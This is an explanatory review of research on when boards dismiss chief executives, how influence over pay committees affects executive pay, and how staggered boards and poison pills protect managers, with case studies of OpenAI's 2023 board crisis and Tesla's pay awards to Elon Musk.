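Companies don't have to reveal why a chief executive left, and both sides usually want the departure to look voluntary. Most studies therefore identify forced departures with some version of a method that the economist Robert Parrino published in 1997. Researchers first count a departure as forced if the press reports that the board pushed the executive out. Among the remaining departures, they also count those of executives under 60 as forced, unless the executive died, fell ill, took another job or announced a retirement at least six months ahead. Finally, they reclassify some of these departures as voluntary, for instance if the executive stays on as chairman. *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2021) compares this method with its own.

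Studies using this and similar methods typically classify 13% to 21% of departures as forced. The age limit causes the same misclassifications as in Coles and colleagues' work on co-opted boards. *Robust Models of CEO Turnover* (Fee, Hadlock and colleagues, 2015) adds that journalists may be quicker to call a departure forced when the company has done badly, which would make dismissals look more closely tied to performance than they are.

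The commercial data firm exechange instead gives each departure a "push-out score". In its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, about a third of departures from 2017 to 2025 score high enough to count as forced, well above the usual academic figures. The yearly share nearly doubled, from 18.7% in 2017 to 36.8% in 2018.

### A model of when boards dismiss

*Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) models a board that hires an executive of unknown ability. Each year the board revises its estimate of that ability using the company's profit and other information, such as changes in market share. It dismisses the executive when the estimate falls below a threshold, which depends on what the board thinks a dismissal costs.

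Suppose the board measures each year's profit against what the company would expect to earn under an average new hire, in percentage points of its assets. Profits depend far more on luck than on the executive, so the board should react cautiously. If the variance of luck is ten times the variance of ability, the best estimate after *t* years is

estimate = (sum of the yearly results) ÷ (10 + *t*)

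*Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025) found a ratio close to ten in data on American companies. With a ratio of ten, 40% of the board's initial uncertainty about an executive remains after 15 years.

Now take a company with $10 billion in assets that falls short by 4 points, or $400 million, every year.

| Years in office | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
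| Board's estimate of ability, in points a year | −0.36 | −0.67 | −0.92 | −1.14 | −1.33 |

Suppose the board always expects an executive it keeps to stay for another five years, and a replacement costs the company 2% of its assets, or $200 million. Replacing the executive is then worth the cost once the estimate falls below −0.4, because 5 × 0.4 = 2. The board should make the change after the second year.

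But suppose the directors also dread the confrontation and the loss of a friend, and behave as if these cost another 4% of assets. The threshold drops to −1.2, and the executive stays until the end of the fifth year. By keeping the executive after year two, the board gives up an expected gain to shareholders of about $133 million. (Taylor's full model is more elaborate. Its board also knows that it can replace a disappointing newcomer later, which makes a change more attractive.)

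Taylor estimated how much dismissing a chief executive would have to cost to explain how often boards did it between 1970 and 2006. The average board behaved as if a dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton that the figure was about $1.3 billion, of which $300 million was the company's real cost of replacing the executive. Taylor attributed the other $1 billion to entrenchment, meaning costs borne by directors rather than shareholders.

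The model predicts that without that $1 billion, boards of S&P 500 companies would dismiss 13% of their chief executives a year, and the companies would be worth 3% more. The gain is small for such a large rise in dismissals because boards already remove the worst executives. Most of the additional executives dismissed would be, in the magazine's words, "bad but not horrible", and each dismissal would bring severance costs and disruption.

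The 3% estimate also holds only if nothing else changes. Taylor expects fewer people would want the job if dismissal were more likely, since dismissed chief executives who go on to run another company typically run one that is 90% smaller. Taylor also points out that shareholders might accept some entrenchment in advance to attract a talented executive, much as in the models of friendly boards.

### What the estimated cost contains

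Taylor's entrenchment cost includes anything that makes boards dismiss fewer chief executives than the model would otherwise predict, apart from the real costs the model measures. Directors' friendship with the chief executive and fear of retaliation would both count. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* presents a model in which a chief executive can punish directors who vote for dismissal and lose, so a director may vote to keep someone they privately think is failing. A shortage of good replacements would also be included, although it has nothing to do with executives' influence over the board.

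Later estimates are lower but still substantial. Lyman, using data up to 2019, found that boards act as if a dismissal costs 4.4% of assets, though the monetary part is only 0.7% of assets. *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) puts the total at 3.4%, or $64 million for the median company, compared with about 6% in Taylor's study. Remesal did not sort departures into forced and voluntary beforehand, and thinks errors in such sorting may explain part of the difference.

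If capture were the main cause, the cost should be much higher where boards are less independent. Lyman found it about 15% higher at companies with few independent directors. Remesal found a difference of only 4% at big companies. At small companies, the more independent boards faced the higher cost, which suggests that small companies have trouble finding a suitable successor. But these comparisons are a weak test of capture because they use formal independence and don't account for co-option.

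Taylor's evidence of leniency comes mainly from the smaller companies in the S&P 500 and from the decades before 1990. In the larger half of the index, the estimated entrenchment cost was close to zero, perhaps because directors there have public reputations to protect. Across the index, the estimate was lower after 1990 than before.

### Departures that follow poor performance

Jenter and Lewellen avoid deciding which departures were forced. They ask how many would not have happened if the company had done well. Some chief executives leave even when results are excellent, because they retire or fall ill, and the departure rate at the best-performing companies shows how common this is. If *P* is the departure rate at some lower level of performance and *P*₀ is the rate at the top, the chance of a departure caused by performance is

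(*P* − *P*₀) ÷ (1 − *P*₀)

In the best-performing tenth of companies, judged by about three years of share returns relative to their industry, 7.7% of chief executives left each year, compared with 18.7% in the worst tenth. The formula gives (0.187 − 0.077) ÷ 0.923, or about 12%. Dividing by 0.923, the share who stayed at the best-performing companies, allows for executives who would have left that year anyway.

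Across all companies, this method attributes 38% of departures to performance. This is probably an underestimate, because the method assumes that performance causes no departures in the top tenth. A second method without that assumption gives 55%. When Jenter and Lewellen applied Parrino's method to nearly the same data, it classified only about a quarter of departures as forced. The departures it classified as voluntary were twice as common among the worst performers as among the best, which is hard to explain if they were all voluntary.

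Long-serving executives also look less entrenched under the new measure. By Parrino's method, the yearly chance of a forced departure falls from 4.6% in the second year of tenure to 1.0% after 17 years, which earlier researchers took as a sign of growing entrenchment. Under the new measure, the yearly chance of a departure caused by performance falls much less, from 7.0% to 5.3%. Much of the apparent protection therefore comes from the age limit in Parrino's method.

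These results weaken the case that boards hardly ever act, but they do not show that boards act often enough. More than 80% of the chief executives in the worst tenth kept their jobs for another year. The measure also includes executives who quit without any action by the board. Remesal, who also considered every departure, estimated that only 1.2% of chief executives a year lose their jobs for poor performance, so counting every departure does not necessarily lead to a higher estimate of dismissals.

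The yearly chance of a performance-related departure also rose from 6.3% to 11.9% when an activist investor campaigned at the company, after allowing for its share returns. Some boards may have needed outside pressure to remove chief executives they should already have removed. But activists also choose companies with problems that returns do not fully capture, so the directors may have been responding to those problems rather than to the campaign.

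Jenter and Lewellen's other main finding is that boards judge chief executives mainly on recent results. Boards gave results from three years earlier about a third of the weight of the previous year's, and mostly ignored anything older. They also reacted to new results about as strongly in an executive's tenth year as in the second. Neither pattern fits the standard model of how boards learn, which Taylor's resembles. In that model, ability never changes, so a result from ten years ago is as informative as last year's. The board should give them equal weight, and should react less to each new result as its evidence builds up.

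This could be sensible if an executive's fit with the company keeps changing, for instance because a new technology calls for different skills. The board's old evidence then goes out of date as fast as new evidence arrives. The changes would have to be large and frequent to explain the data. Directors might instead have short memories. Neither explanation requires a captured board, which makes it harder to treat a low dismissal rate as proof of capture.

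### Dismissals after industry downturns

If a company's shares fall by 30% while the rest of its industry falls by 25%, most of the loss probably has nothing to do with the chief executive. A careful board would set aside the industry's fall and judge the executive on the rest. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, tested whether boards do this, using 3,365 departures from 1993 to 2009. They found that boards only partly set aside the industry's performance. When it dropped from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the chance of a forced departure doubled.

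Directors may dismiss more executives in industry downturns because they blame them for bad luck, but Jenter and Kanaan also consider two explanations in which the board behaves sensibly. In an industry with a few large companies, one executive's decisions can hurt all of them, so that executive is partly responsible for the industry's results. A downturn may also call for different skills or expose weaknesses that good times hide. Downturns made dismissal more likely mostly for executives who were already doing worse than their industry, which fits the idea that bad times expose weaknesses. Share prices reacted no differently to departures in industry recessions and booms, according to Jenter and Kanaan's internet appendix (2014), so investors did not seem to regard the recession dismissals as worse decisions.

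A lenient board could produce the same pattern. It might keep a weak executive while the whole industry is making money, and act only when losses bring complaints. The mistake would then be keeping the executive during the boom. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman et al., 2014) suggests nearly the opposite, that errors arise when shareholders heavily influence dismissal decisions.

Fee and colleagues dispute the finding that boards punish chief executives for bad luck. They showed that the effect of industry returns depends on choices such as how researchers classify departures and whether they limit the influence of a few extreme returns. In almost all of their models, industry returns had no convincing effect of their own. The link between dismissal and the company's own performance held in every check, so the claim that boards respond to poor results is much more secure than the claim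 that they punish bad luck.

### OpenAI in November 2023

Boards find it hardest to remove an executive whose company is thriving. Jenter and Lewellen found that after corporate misconduct ended, the yearly chance of a performance-related departure rose from about 6% to 16%, but it did not rise significantly where performance was very high. OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive a year after the company launched its very successful chatbot, ChatGPT.

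On 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the six directors had made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was removed as chairman and quit the company that day.

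On paper, few boards were freer to dismiss a chief executive than OpenAI's. A nonprofit controlled the business, the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and no shareholder could vote them out. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. The directors appointed one interim chief executive, Mira Murati, and then another, Emmett Shear, within three days.

But by Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and in the following hours more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

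The directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, but the replacement cost, *C*, was almost the whole company. Shleifer and Vishny had described executives whose key staff would leave with them, though nothing shows that Altman cultivated such loyalty to avoid dismissal. The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

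Former directors later explained why they had removed Altman. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. His testimony is direct evidence that the make-up of a board can decide whether a dismissal comes to a vote.

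The same testimony supports the view that the board simply made a mistake. Sutskever said that much of the memo's evidence came from Murati, that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the decision. On this view, the directors acted on evidence they had not checked and badly underestimated how disruptive replacing Altman would be. His return corrected their error, so it is weak evidence of entrenchment. A board that had prepared a successor, warned Microsoft and explained its reasons might also have faced much less disruption.

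The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and reached a conclusion between these positions. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary also criticised the board for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Bret Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary came out.

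## Does influence over pay committees raise pay?

Researchers have many more pay decisions than dismissals to study, because a board sets pay every year but may go ten years without having to dismiss a chief executive. The managerial-power and talent-market views disagree most clearly on whether similar executives earn more when the directors who set their pay are easier to influence.

### Committees, takeover laws and large shareholders

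The simplest test compares executive pay set by committees made up entirely of independent directors with pay set by committees that include other directors. *Executive Compensation: A Survey of Theory and Evidence* (Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter, 2017) reports that such studies tend to find no difference.

The listing rules proposed in 2002 offered a better test. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009) found that pay fell at companies that had to change their boards. But Guthrie and colleagues (2012) showed that two unusual companies accounted for almost all of the fall, and that without them, the requirement for independent committees had raised pay. An increase would fit Coles and colleagues' results on co-opted directors. Whether or not pay rose, the rules provide little evidence that formal independence holds it down.

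Evidence on takeover protection is more favourable to the managerial-power view. Such protection should lower pay if boards bargain hard. Studies of companies that adopted takeover defences have mixed results on whether pay rose afterwards, and they cannot isolate the effect of protection because companies choose their own defences.

Between 1985 and 1997, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, whether or not a company wanted the protection. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared pay at companies incorporated in those states with pay elsewhere, before and after the laws. As Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter report, pay rose by about 5% at companies without a large shareholder. At companies with a large shareholder, pay hardly rose, but boards tied it more closely to profits.

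Boards strengthened incentives mainly where pay did not rise. This makes it harder for supporters of the talent-market view to explain the raises as compensation for riskier incentive pay that boards needed to replace the discipline of takeovers. The state laws are an imperfect experiment and the 5% effect is modest, but it is in the direction that the managerial-power view predicts.

### Pay for luck

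An oil company's profits depend heavily on the price of oil, which its chief executive does not control. When Saudi Arabia raised production in late 1985, for instance, the price collapsed for everyone. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Bertrand and Mullainathan used such movements to test whether boards pay executives for luck. They split performance into parts:

company performance = chief executive's actions + effect of observable luck + noise

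They first estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price could predict, then measured how pay responded to that part. Suppose profits rise by $300 million in a year, and past experience suggests that the oil price accounts for $250 million of that. A board that did not pay for luck would reward the executive for only the other $50 million.

Executives' pay rose about as much for a dollar their company gained through luck as for any other dollar it gained. The result was similar when the luck came from exchange rates or industry-wide growth. Pay for luck was weaker at better-governed companies, and each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%.

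The talent-market view can explain much of the basic result. When the oil price rises, every oil company becomes more valuable and will bid more for a good executive, as in Gabaix and Landier's model. Shareholders may also want to link pay to the oil price so that the executive responds when it is high, for instance by drilling more. These arguments explain the finding about large shareholders less well, since companies that have one on the board hire in the same market as the others. However, those companies may differ in other ways, for example if a founding family owns the shares and employs a relative.

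Tax may explain some pay for luck in later years. From 1993, a company could deduct more than $1 million of a top executive's annual pay only if the excess counted as performance-based. Options qualified only if their payoff came solely from a rise in the share price. An option tied to an industry index did not qualify, because it can pay out when the shares fall if the index falls further. This weakens Bebchuk and Fried's argument that boards serving shareholders would have used such options. But Bertrand and Mullainathan's data come almost entirely from before 1993, so the tax rule can't explain their result.

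Accounting rules also influenced pay. Until the mid-2000s, granting an option did not reduce reported profits if its exercise price equaled the day's share price, but did if the exercise price was lower. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter report that options fell from 39% of chief executives' pay in the S&P 1500 to 22% after the rules changed. The true cost of an option had not changed, so boards apparently chose how to pay people based on the accounting treatment. Neither hard bargaining by shareholders nor capture by executives explains this particularly well.

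In a later version of the luck argument, boards reward executives for good luck without penalising them equally for bad luck. *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (Daniel, Li and Naveen, 2020) tested this on data from 1992 to 2014. The test requires at least 17 choices, such as which companies belong to an industry and whether to measure yearly or monthly returns. Daniel, Li and Naveen tried more than 200 combinations of these choices. Fewer than 3% showed the claimed pattern with statistical significance at the 10% level, when chance alone should produce about 5%.

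Daniel and colleagues reproduced the original finding with the original method, but it disappeared after small changes and in data from 2002 onwards. They did not find it even at companies with weak boards or many co-opted directors. So executives seem to lose about as much from bad luck as they gain from good luck. That removes a popular piece of evidence for rent extraction, although executives' pay still seems to depend partly on luck.

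Influence may matter more in the choice of what to reward. In 2004, the retailer Home Depot told shareholders that its chief executive's long-term incentives would depend on three-year share returns. The share price then plummeted, and in the next year's filing the company based the incentives on earnings instead. Morse and colleagues (2011) tested more widely whether pay followed whichever measure, profitability or share returns, made the executive look better. In Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter's summary, such switching accounted for 10% to 30% of the link between pay and performance, and was more common where the chief executive had appointed more of the board. A board might honestly decide that it had chosen a poor measure, but this should not happen more often when the chief executive has picked more of the directors.

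### Choosing well-paid companies for comparison

Richard Grasso, who ran the New York Stock Exchange until 2003, received a $187 million pay package that caused a scandal. The exchange had compared Grasso's pay with pay at financial companies many times its size, including Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, but not with pay at any other stock exchange. Even its pay consultant acknowledged that the list ignored the usual criteria. The list did have some basis in the job market, since Grasso's predecessor went on to run the insurer Aetna, Grasso's successor came from Citicorp, and a later head of the exchange left to run Merrill.

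Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, tell this story before testing how ordinary companies choose their peer groups. Companies had to start naming their peers in December 2006. Faulkender and Yang collected the peer lists of 657 large and mid-sized companies, which had an average of 18 names each.

Chief executives earned about 0.58% more at companies whose chosen peer group had 1% higher median pay, after allowing for size, performance and other differences. Pay at companies of the same size and industry added almost nothing to the prediction, so pay at the chosen peers seemed to matter more.

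Faulkender and Yang tested whether boards favoured well-paid peers by matching each chosen peer with a company the board had passed over that looked equally suitable by industry, size, prominence and past movement of executives. At the median company, the chosen peers paid their chief executives 10.7% more than the matched companies did, a difference of about $470,000. The chosen peers tended to pay more than their matches at 55% of companies and less at 35%.

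This selection was worth roughly 6% of pay (10.7% multiplied by 0.58), or nearly $400,000 for the median chief executive in the sample. The estimate assumes that peers' pay causes the company to pay more, and doesn't just reflect something the company and its peers have in common.

The lean was larger at companies where the chief executive had served for more than five and a half years (16.3%, against 4.4% elsewhere). It was also larger, in dollars, where directors sat on many other boards. But chief executives who chaired their own boards had almost the same advantage in total pay as those who did not, which does not fit well with an explanation based on power. Faulkender told the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2009) that there was gaming, "but it could be much more egregious", because boards mostly compared themselves with companies of similar size.

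Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen (2011), in *Are All CEOs Above Average?*, also found that boards chose well-paid peers, but attributed this to boards choosing larger companies, which pay more because of their size. Faulkender and Yang found a preference for companies with highly paid executives, but none for larger companies.

Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter describe the main talent-market reply, from Albuquerque and colleagues (2013), which is that a board with an unusually able chief executive should compare that person with other unusually able people, who earn more. Albuquerque and colleagues found that signs of talent and signs of weak governance both predicted a well-paid peer group, but the part predicted by talent explained more of the chief executive's own pay. This is a serious objection, though talent and power are hard to separate because a successful executive usually has more of both. An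 earlier study also found that chief executives who earned less than those at similar companies were more likely to get a raise when they had performed well and the labour market was tight, as we would expect if boards were worried about losing them.

The response to disclosure is harder to explain by talent. Faulkender and Yang (2012) found in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?* that boards kept padding their peer lists even after shareholders could read them, and that the practice intensified at companies with large or busy boards and few institutional shareholders. These companies actively added well-paid peers and dropped poorly paid ones. For talent to explain this, boards would have to have decided that their executives had become more talented at the very companies where oversight was weakest.

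### Consultants with other business to lose

A pay consultant whose firm also runs the company's pension scheme could lose that work by annoying management. A 2007 report for the US House of Representatives, *Conflicts of Interest Among Executive Compensation Consultants*, examined 250 of the largest American companies. The median chief executive salary was 67% higher at those whose consultants had the largest conflicts. In 30 cases, a company had told shareholders that its consultant was "independent" while paying the same firm for other services.

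The 67% figure is weak evidence by itself, because big companies pay more and also buy more services. Murphy and Sandino (2010), in *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants*, studied the services in more detail and still found higher pay in the United States and Canada where the consultant sold other services. But they also found that American companies paid 13% more when the consultant worked for the board's committee than when it worked for management, and the conflict of interest should have the opposite effect. Two other studies covered by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter found no extra pay at companies whose consultants had other services to sell.

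In 2009 the SEC required companies to disclose fees above $120,000 that they paid their compensation consultants for other work. Partners at several large consulting firms left to set up specialist firms that gave only pay advice, and the specialists' market share rose from 35% in 2006 to 70% in 2012. *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?* (Chu, Faasse and Rau, 2018) examined which clients moved to the specialists. Companies with high pay and a board under the chief executive's influence were the most likely to move. They may have wanted an adviser who looked independent but would still approve generous pay. They also faced the most criticism, and may have switched for that reason.

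Replacing a consultant can also lower pay. Chacon, Gordon and Yore found that boards tended to dismiss consultants who recommended pay far from the appropriate level, especially if it was too high. The new consultants put fewer highly paid executives in the peer group, and pay fell. Boards were less likely to make these replacements where the chief executive was powerful or poorly monitored. The consultant's other contracts therefore seem to matter less than who can dismiss the consultant.

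### Backdated options

Companies normally set an option's exercise price at the share price on the day of the grant, so a false date can make the option more valuable. Suppose a board grants a million options on 20 June, when the shares trade at $30, but records the date as 3 June, when they traded at $20. The executive starts with a gain of $10 million, although the company's records show ordinary options with no built-in gain.

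Researchers knew by 1997 that share prices tended to rise just after companies granted options. One explanation was that boards granted options shortly before announcing good news. Erik Lie found in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005) that the whole stock market also tended to rise after the recorded grant dates. Directors may know that their own company is about to do well, but they can't predict the whole market, so the pattern suggests that some dates were chosen later, by looking back for a day when the market was low.

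A rule change in August 2002 provided a second test. Companies now had to report grants within two business days, which left little time to choose a date in hindsight. Heron and Lie (2007) found that the pattern vanished for grants reported within a day but persisted for those reported late. In later work, they estimated that about 30% of companies had manipulated grant dates between 1996 and 2005.

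Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer (2010), in *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors*, ranked the share price on each option grant date against the other prices that month. A date chosen without hindsight should fall on the lowest price only about one time in twenty. Suspiciously well-timed grants were more common where independent directors were a minority, where no large outside shareholder sat on the pay committee, and where the chief executive had served a long time. Independent directors also received such grants, often at companies where the chief executive did too.

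Companies with lucky grants also paid their chief executives more overall, so the hidden gains from backdating do not seem to have replaced other pay. This weakens the defense that backdating was just a cheaper way to pay the market rate. It did avoid an accounting charge and preserve a tax deduction, but through accounting fraud and tax evasion. The main limitation is that most companies did not backdate, and the 2002 rule nearly ended the practice.

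Perks such as private use of the company jet are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When the SEC required fuller disclosure in 2006, companies that had not previously reported perks cut them by 34%. But some of those perks may have been efficient, and boards may have cut them only to avoid bad press.

### What say-on-pay votes changed

American companies have had to hold say-on-pay votes since 2011, and they seldom lose. Conyon (2014) noted that very few resolutions failed in the early years, and the failure rate has generally been about 1% to 3% a year since. Average support of 92% in 2026 suggests that defeats are still rare. As with elections of directors, high support doesn't show that shareholders are satisfied, since boards may remove the worst terms before the vote.

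Better evidence comes from countries that introduced the votes at different times. *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (Ferri and Maber, 2013) studied Britain, which adopted them in 2002. Companies that received many hostile votes often removed terms that rewarded failure, such as generous severance, and made pay more sensitive to poor results. Correa and Lel (2016) compared 38 countries and found that chief executives' pay grew more slowly after say-on-pay laws and followed performance more closely. Countries that passed such laws may have been turning against high pay anyway, so the laws may not explain all of the change.

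A company may also replace its pay consultant after a weak vote. The HR Policy Association's *Guide to Consultant RFP*, which advises employers on hiring pay consultants, calls low support a common reason to look for a new one. If pay tends to fall after such changes, as Chacon and colleagues found, an advisory vote can have some effect without being binding. The vote seems to mainly affect the terms that annoy shareholders most, as Bebchuk and Fried's account of outrage would predict. Shareholders would have less need of such a vote if a strong board bargained for them.

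### Tesla's awards to Elon Musk

In 2017, Tesla's directors began discussing a new pay award with Elon Musk, who was chief executive and chairman and owned about 22% of the shares. The Delaware Court of Chancery found in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024) that Musk proposed the terms and largely controlled the timetable. Musk testified that he had, in effect, negotiated against himself. The chair of the pay committee was a long-standing friend of his, and Tesla's general counsel, who did much of the work on the company's side, had been his divorce lawyer. The committee did not compare the award with pay at similar companies.

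The award came in 12 parts, each an option to buy 1% of the shares Tesla had in January 2018. Musk would earn them only if Tesla met ambitious targets for its market value and operations. Most votes from other shareholders supported the award. Tesla had met every target by January 2023. A year later, the options were worth more than $51 billion, according to the shareholder who had sued to cancel them.

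In January 2024, the court ruled for that shareholder. It found that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of the award, that the directors had not shown the process or the price to be fair, and that they had not properly informed shareholders before the vote. It cancelled the whole award. That June, other investors voted a majority of their shares to ratify it, but the court held that the vote had no legal effect.

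The Delaware Supreme Court restored Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla pay award on 19 December 2025 without deciding whether the directors had breached their duties. The justices had "varying views on the liability determination" but agreed that cancellation was the wrong remedy, according to the ruling quoted by O'Connell (2025) in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*. Cancellation would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* that shareholders could not return what they had gained from that work. The court awarded $1 to the shareholder who sued, who had proposed no other remedy.

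So the ruling did not endorse the board's conduct or reject the trial court's criticism of it. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) added that the trial court's findings on independence and control would lose their force if the court upheld SB 21. The court upheld it two months later.

Shareholders had already approved a much larger award in November 2025. It covers about 423.7 million shares, again split into 12 parts with targets for market value and operations, and could be worth around $1 trillion if Tesla meets every target. Musk must generally hold any shares he earns for five years, according to IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026). Tesla valued the award at $132.3 billion when granting it. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026) reports that the total in its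 title also includes a $26.1 billion interim award that is now void, and that Musk received no cash and unlocked no shares in 2025.

On 3 December 2026, Tesla's shareholders backed the company's 2025 executive pay in an advisory vote and re-elected Musk to the board. The pay vote neither granted new shares nor approved the award again, according to a Chinese news report on the meeting (Li, 2026). In September, the SEC had cleared a programme to vote small investors' shares automatically with the board (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*).

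Musk's awards are a poor guide to how boards pay an ordinary chief executive, who typically owns well under 1% of the company. Musk owned 22% of Tesla's shares and already stood to gain about $11 billion from every $50 billion increase in its value, so the board had less need to pay him for effort. He could also influence board elections with his own votes, and investors linked much of the company's value to him. Bebchuk and Fried restricted their theory to companies without a controlling shareholder, and the trial court found that Musk was one.

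The case doesn't fit the talent-market view much better. Gabaix and Landier's model assumes that rival companies can bid for an executive, but no rival could have offered Musk a company like Tesla to run. The threat was that he would give more attention to his other companies. Other shareholders twice supported the 2018 award, the second time after a court had detailed how the board arrived at it. They may have judged that Tesla was worth more if Musk was satisfied, even if the directors had bargained badly.

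### Findings that survive the talent-market reply

Backdating of stock options is the strongest of this evidence that influence over pay committees raises pay. Competition for talent can explain high pay, but it can't explain why companies falsified the dates of option grants, a practice that was more common where boards were weak. The increase in pay after state takeover laws is also fairly strong evidence, because it happened only at companies without a large shareholder.

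The evidence on peer groups is more evenly balanced. Talent probably explains part of the preference for well-paid peers, but not why that preference grew at poorly monitored companies after they disclosed their peer groups. Pay for luck can also occur in a competitive market, so the support it gives the managerial-power view comes from its being less common at companies with large shareholders on the board. The claims that boards shield executives from bad luck and that consultants' other contracts raise pay deserve little weight because they have not held up well.

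The surviving effects on ordinary pay are modest. Takeover laws raised it by about 5% at the exposed companies, and favourable peer groups may have added about 6%. Coles and colleagues estimated an increase of about 7% for three more co-opted directors. These figures overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Each is far too small to explain a sixfold rise in pay. But they could understate the cost to shareholders as a whole, because overpayment at some companies spreads to others.

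## Do staggered boards and poison pills protect poor managers?

Staggered boards and poison pills make it harder for an outsider to buy a company and replace its leaders. Directors can still dismiss a chief executive, so these defences protect executives mainly where the board is unwilling to do so. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether companies with these defences end up worth less.

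### How the two defences work together

A board can adopt a poison pill in a day, without shareholder approval. The pill lets all other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if one investor's stake reaches a set threshold, commonly between 10% and 20%.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder who owns 15 of them triggers the pill. Each of the other 85 shares lets its owner buy two new ones for a total of $10, half their market price. If every owner does so, they buy 170 new shares and pay the company $850.

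value of the company = 1,000 + 850 = $1,850

number of shares = 100 + 170 = 270

value of one share = 1,850 ÷ 270 ≈ $6.85

The bidder's 15 shares are now about 5.6% of the company instead of 15%, and their value has dropped from $150 to about $103. The other shareholders have gained the $47 the bidder lost. The bidder also now needs 136 shares for a majority, up from 51.

Bidders almost never trigger a pill on purpose. But the board can cancel the pill for a token payment, so a bidder the directors reject can try to replace them with people who will cancel it.

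If all the directors stand for election every year, the bidder can win the whole board at the next annual meeting. On a staggered board of nine, only three seats are open each year. A bidder who wins all three still faces six of the old directors, who can keep the pill in place, and must win at least two more seats a year later to get a majority. A bidder who appears a month before an annual meeting therefore needs about 13 months to win control, and one who appears just after a meeting needs nearly two years. The bidder must keep its financing available throughout without knowing whether it will win. Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon note in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018) that the time and cost of such a campaign can be enough to deter a bid.

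Each defence is much weaker alone. Without a pill, the bidder could buy a majority of the shares directly, and few directors would resist an owner who was certain to replace them within two years. If the board isn't staggered, a pill may hold a bidder off only until the next election. But since any board can adopt a pill at short notice, a company with a staggered board and no pill in place has almost as much protection as a company with both.

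### What happened to hostile bids

Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids made from 1996 to 2000 in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002). No bidder won control through elections when the target had an "effective" staggered board, meaning one that shareholders could not get around by dismissing directors mid-term or by adding seats and filling them.

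| What happened to the target | No effective staggered board | Effective staggered board |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| The first bidder bought it | 34% | 14% |
| Another company bought it | 32% | 25% |

Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian estimated that effective staggered boards lowered the returns of hostile targets' shareholders by 8% to 10%. Buyers took over 39% of the targets with an effective staggered board and 66% of those without one. A staggered board might still benefit shareholders by forcing bidders to pay more, but if shareholders gain nothing when their company stays independent, the average premium must be about 1.7 times as large for them to break even. Premiums in the sample did not rise nearly that much.

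Hostile bids are rare, however. *Board Classification and Managerial Entrenchment* (2008), by Thomas Bates, David Becher and Michael Lemmon, looked at takeovers more broadly, using data from 1990 to 2002. Once a company had received an offer, a staggered board did not affect whether it was acquired. Shareholders of targets with staggered boards earned about the same return as other targets' shareholders and received a larger share of the total gain from the deal. Companies with staggered boards were less likely to receive an offer, but the effect on their value was small.

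The two studies are compatible. In a friendly takeover, the directors agree to the sale and cancel any pill themselves, so it hardly matters how long replacing them would take. A staggered board makes a large difference only when the directors want to refuse the sale, which is also when entrenchment is most likely to be a problem. But neither study shows that the companies that fought off bidders had poor managers, since a good board would also refuse a low offer.

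### Comparing protected and unprotected companies

Another test for harm is whether companies with more defences are worth less. In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick scored about 1,500 large companies by how many of 24 provisions restricting shareholders' rights they had. Companies with more of them were less valuable and less profitable. An investor who bought the companies with the fewest restrictions and bet against those with the most would have earned an extra 8.5% a year during the 1990s, after allowing for risk.

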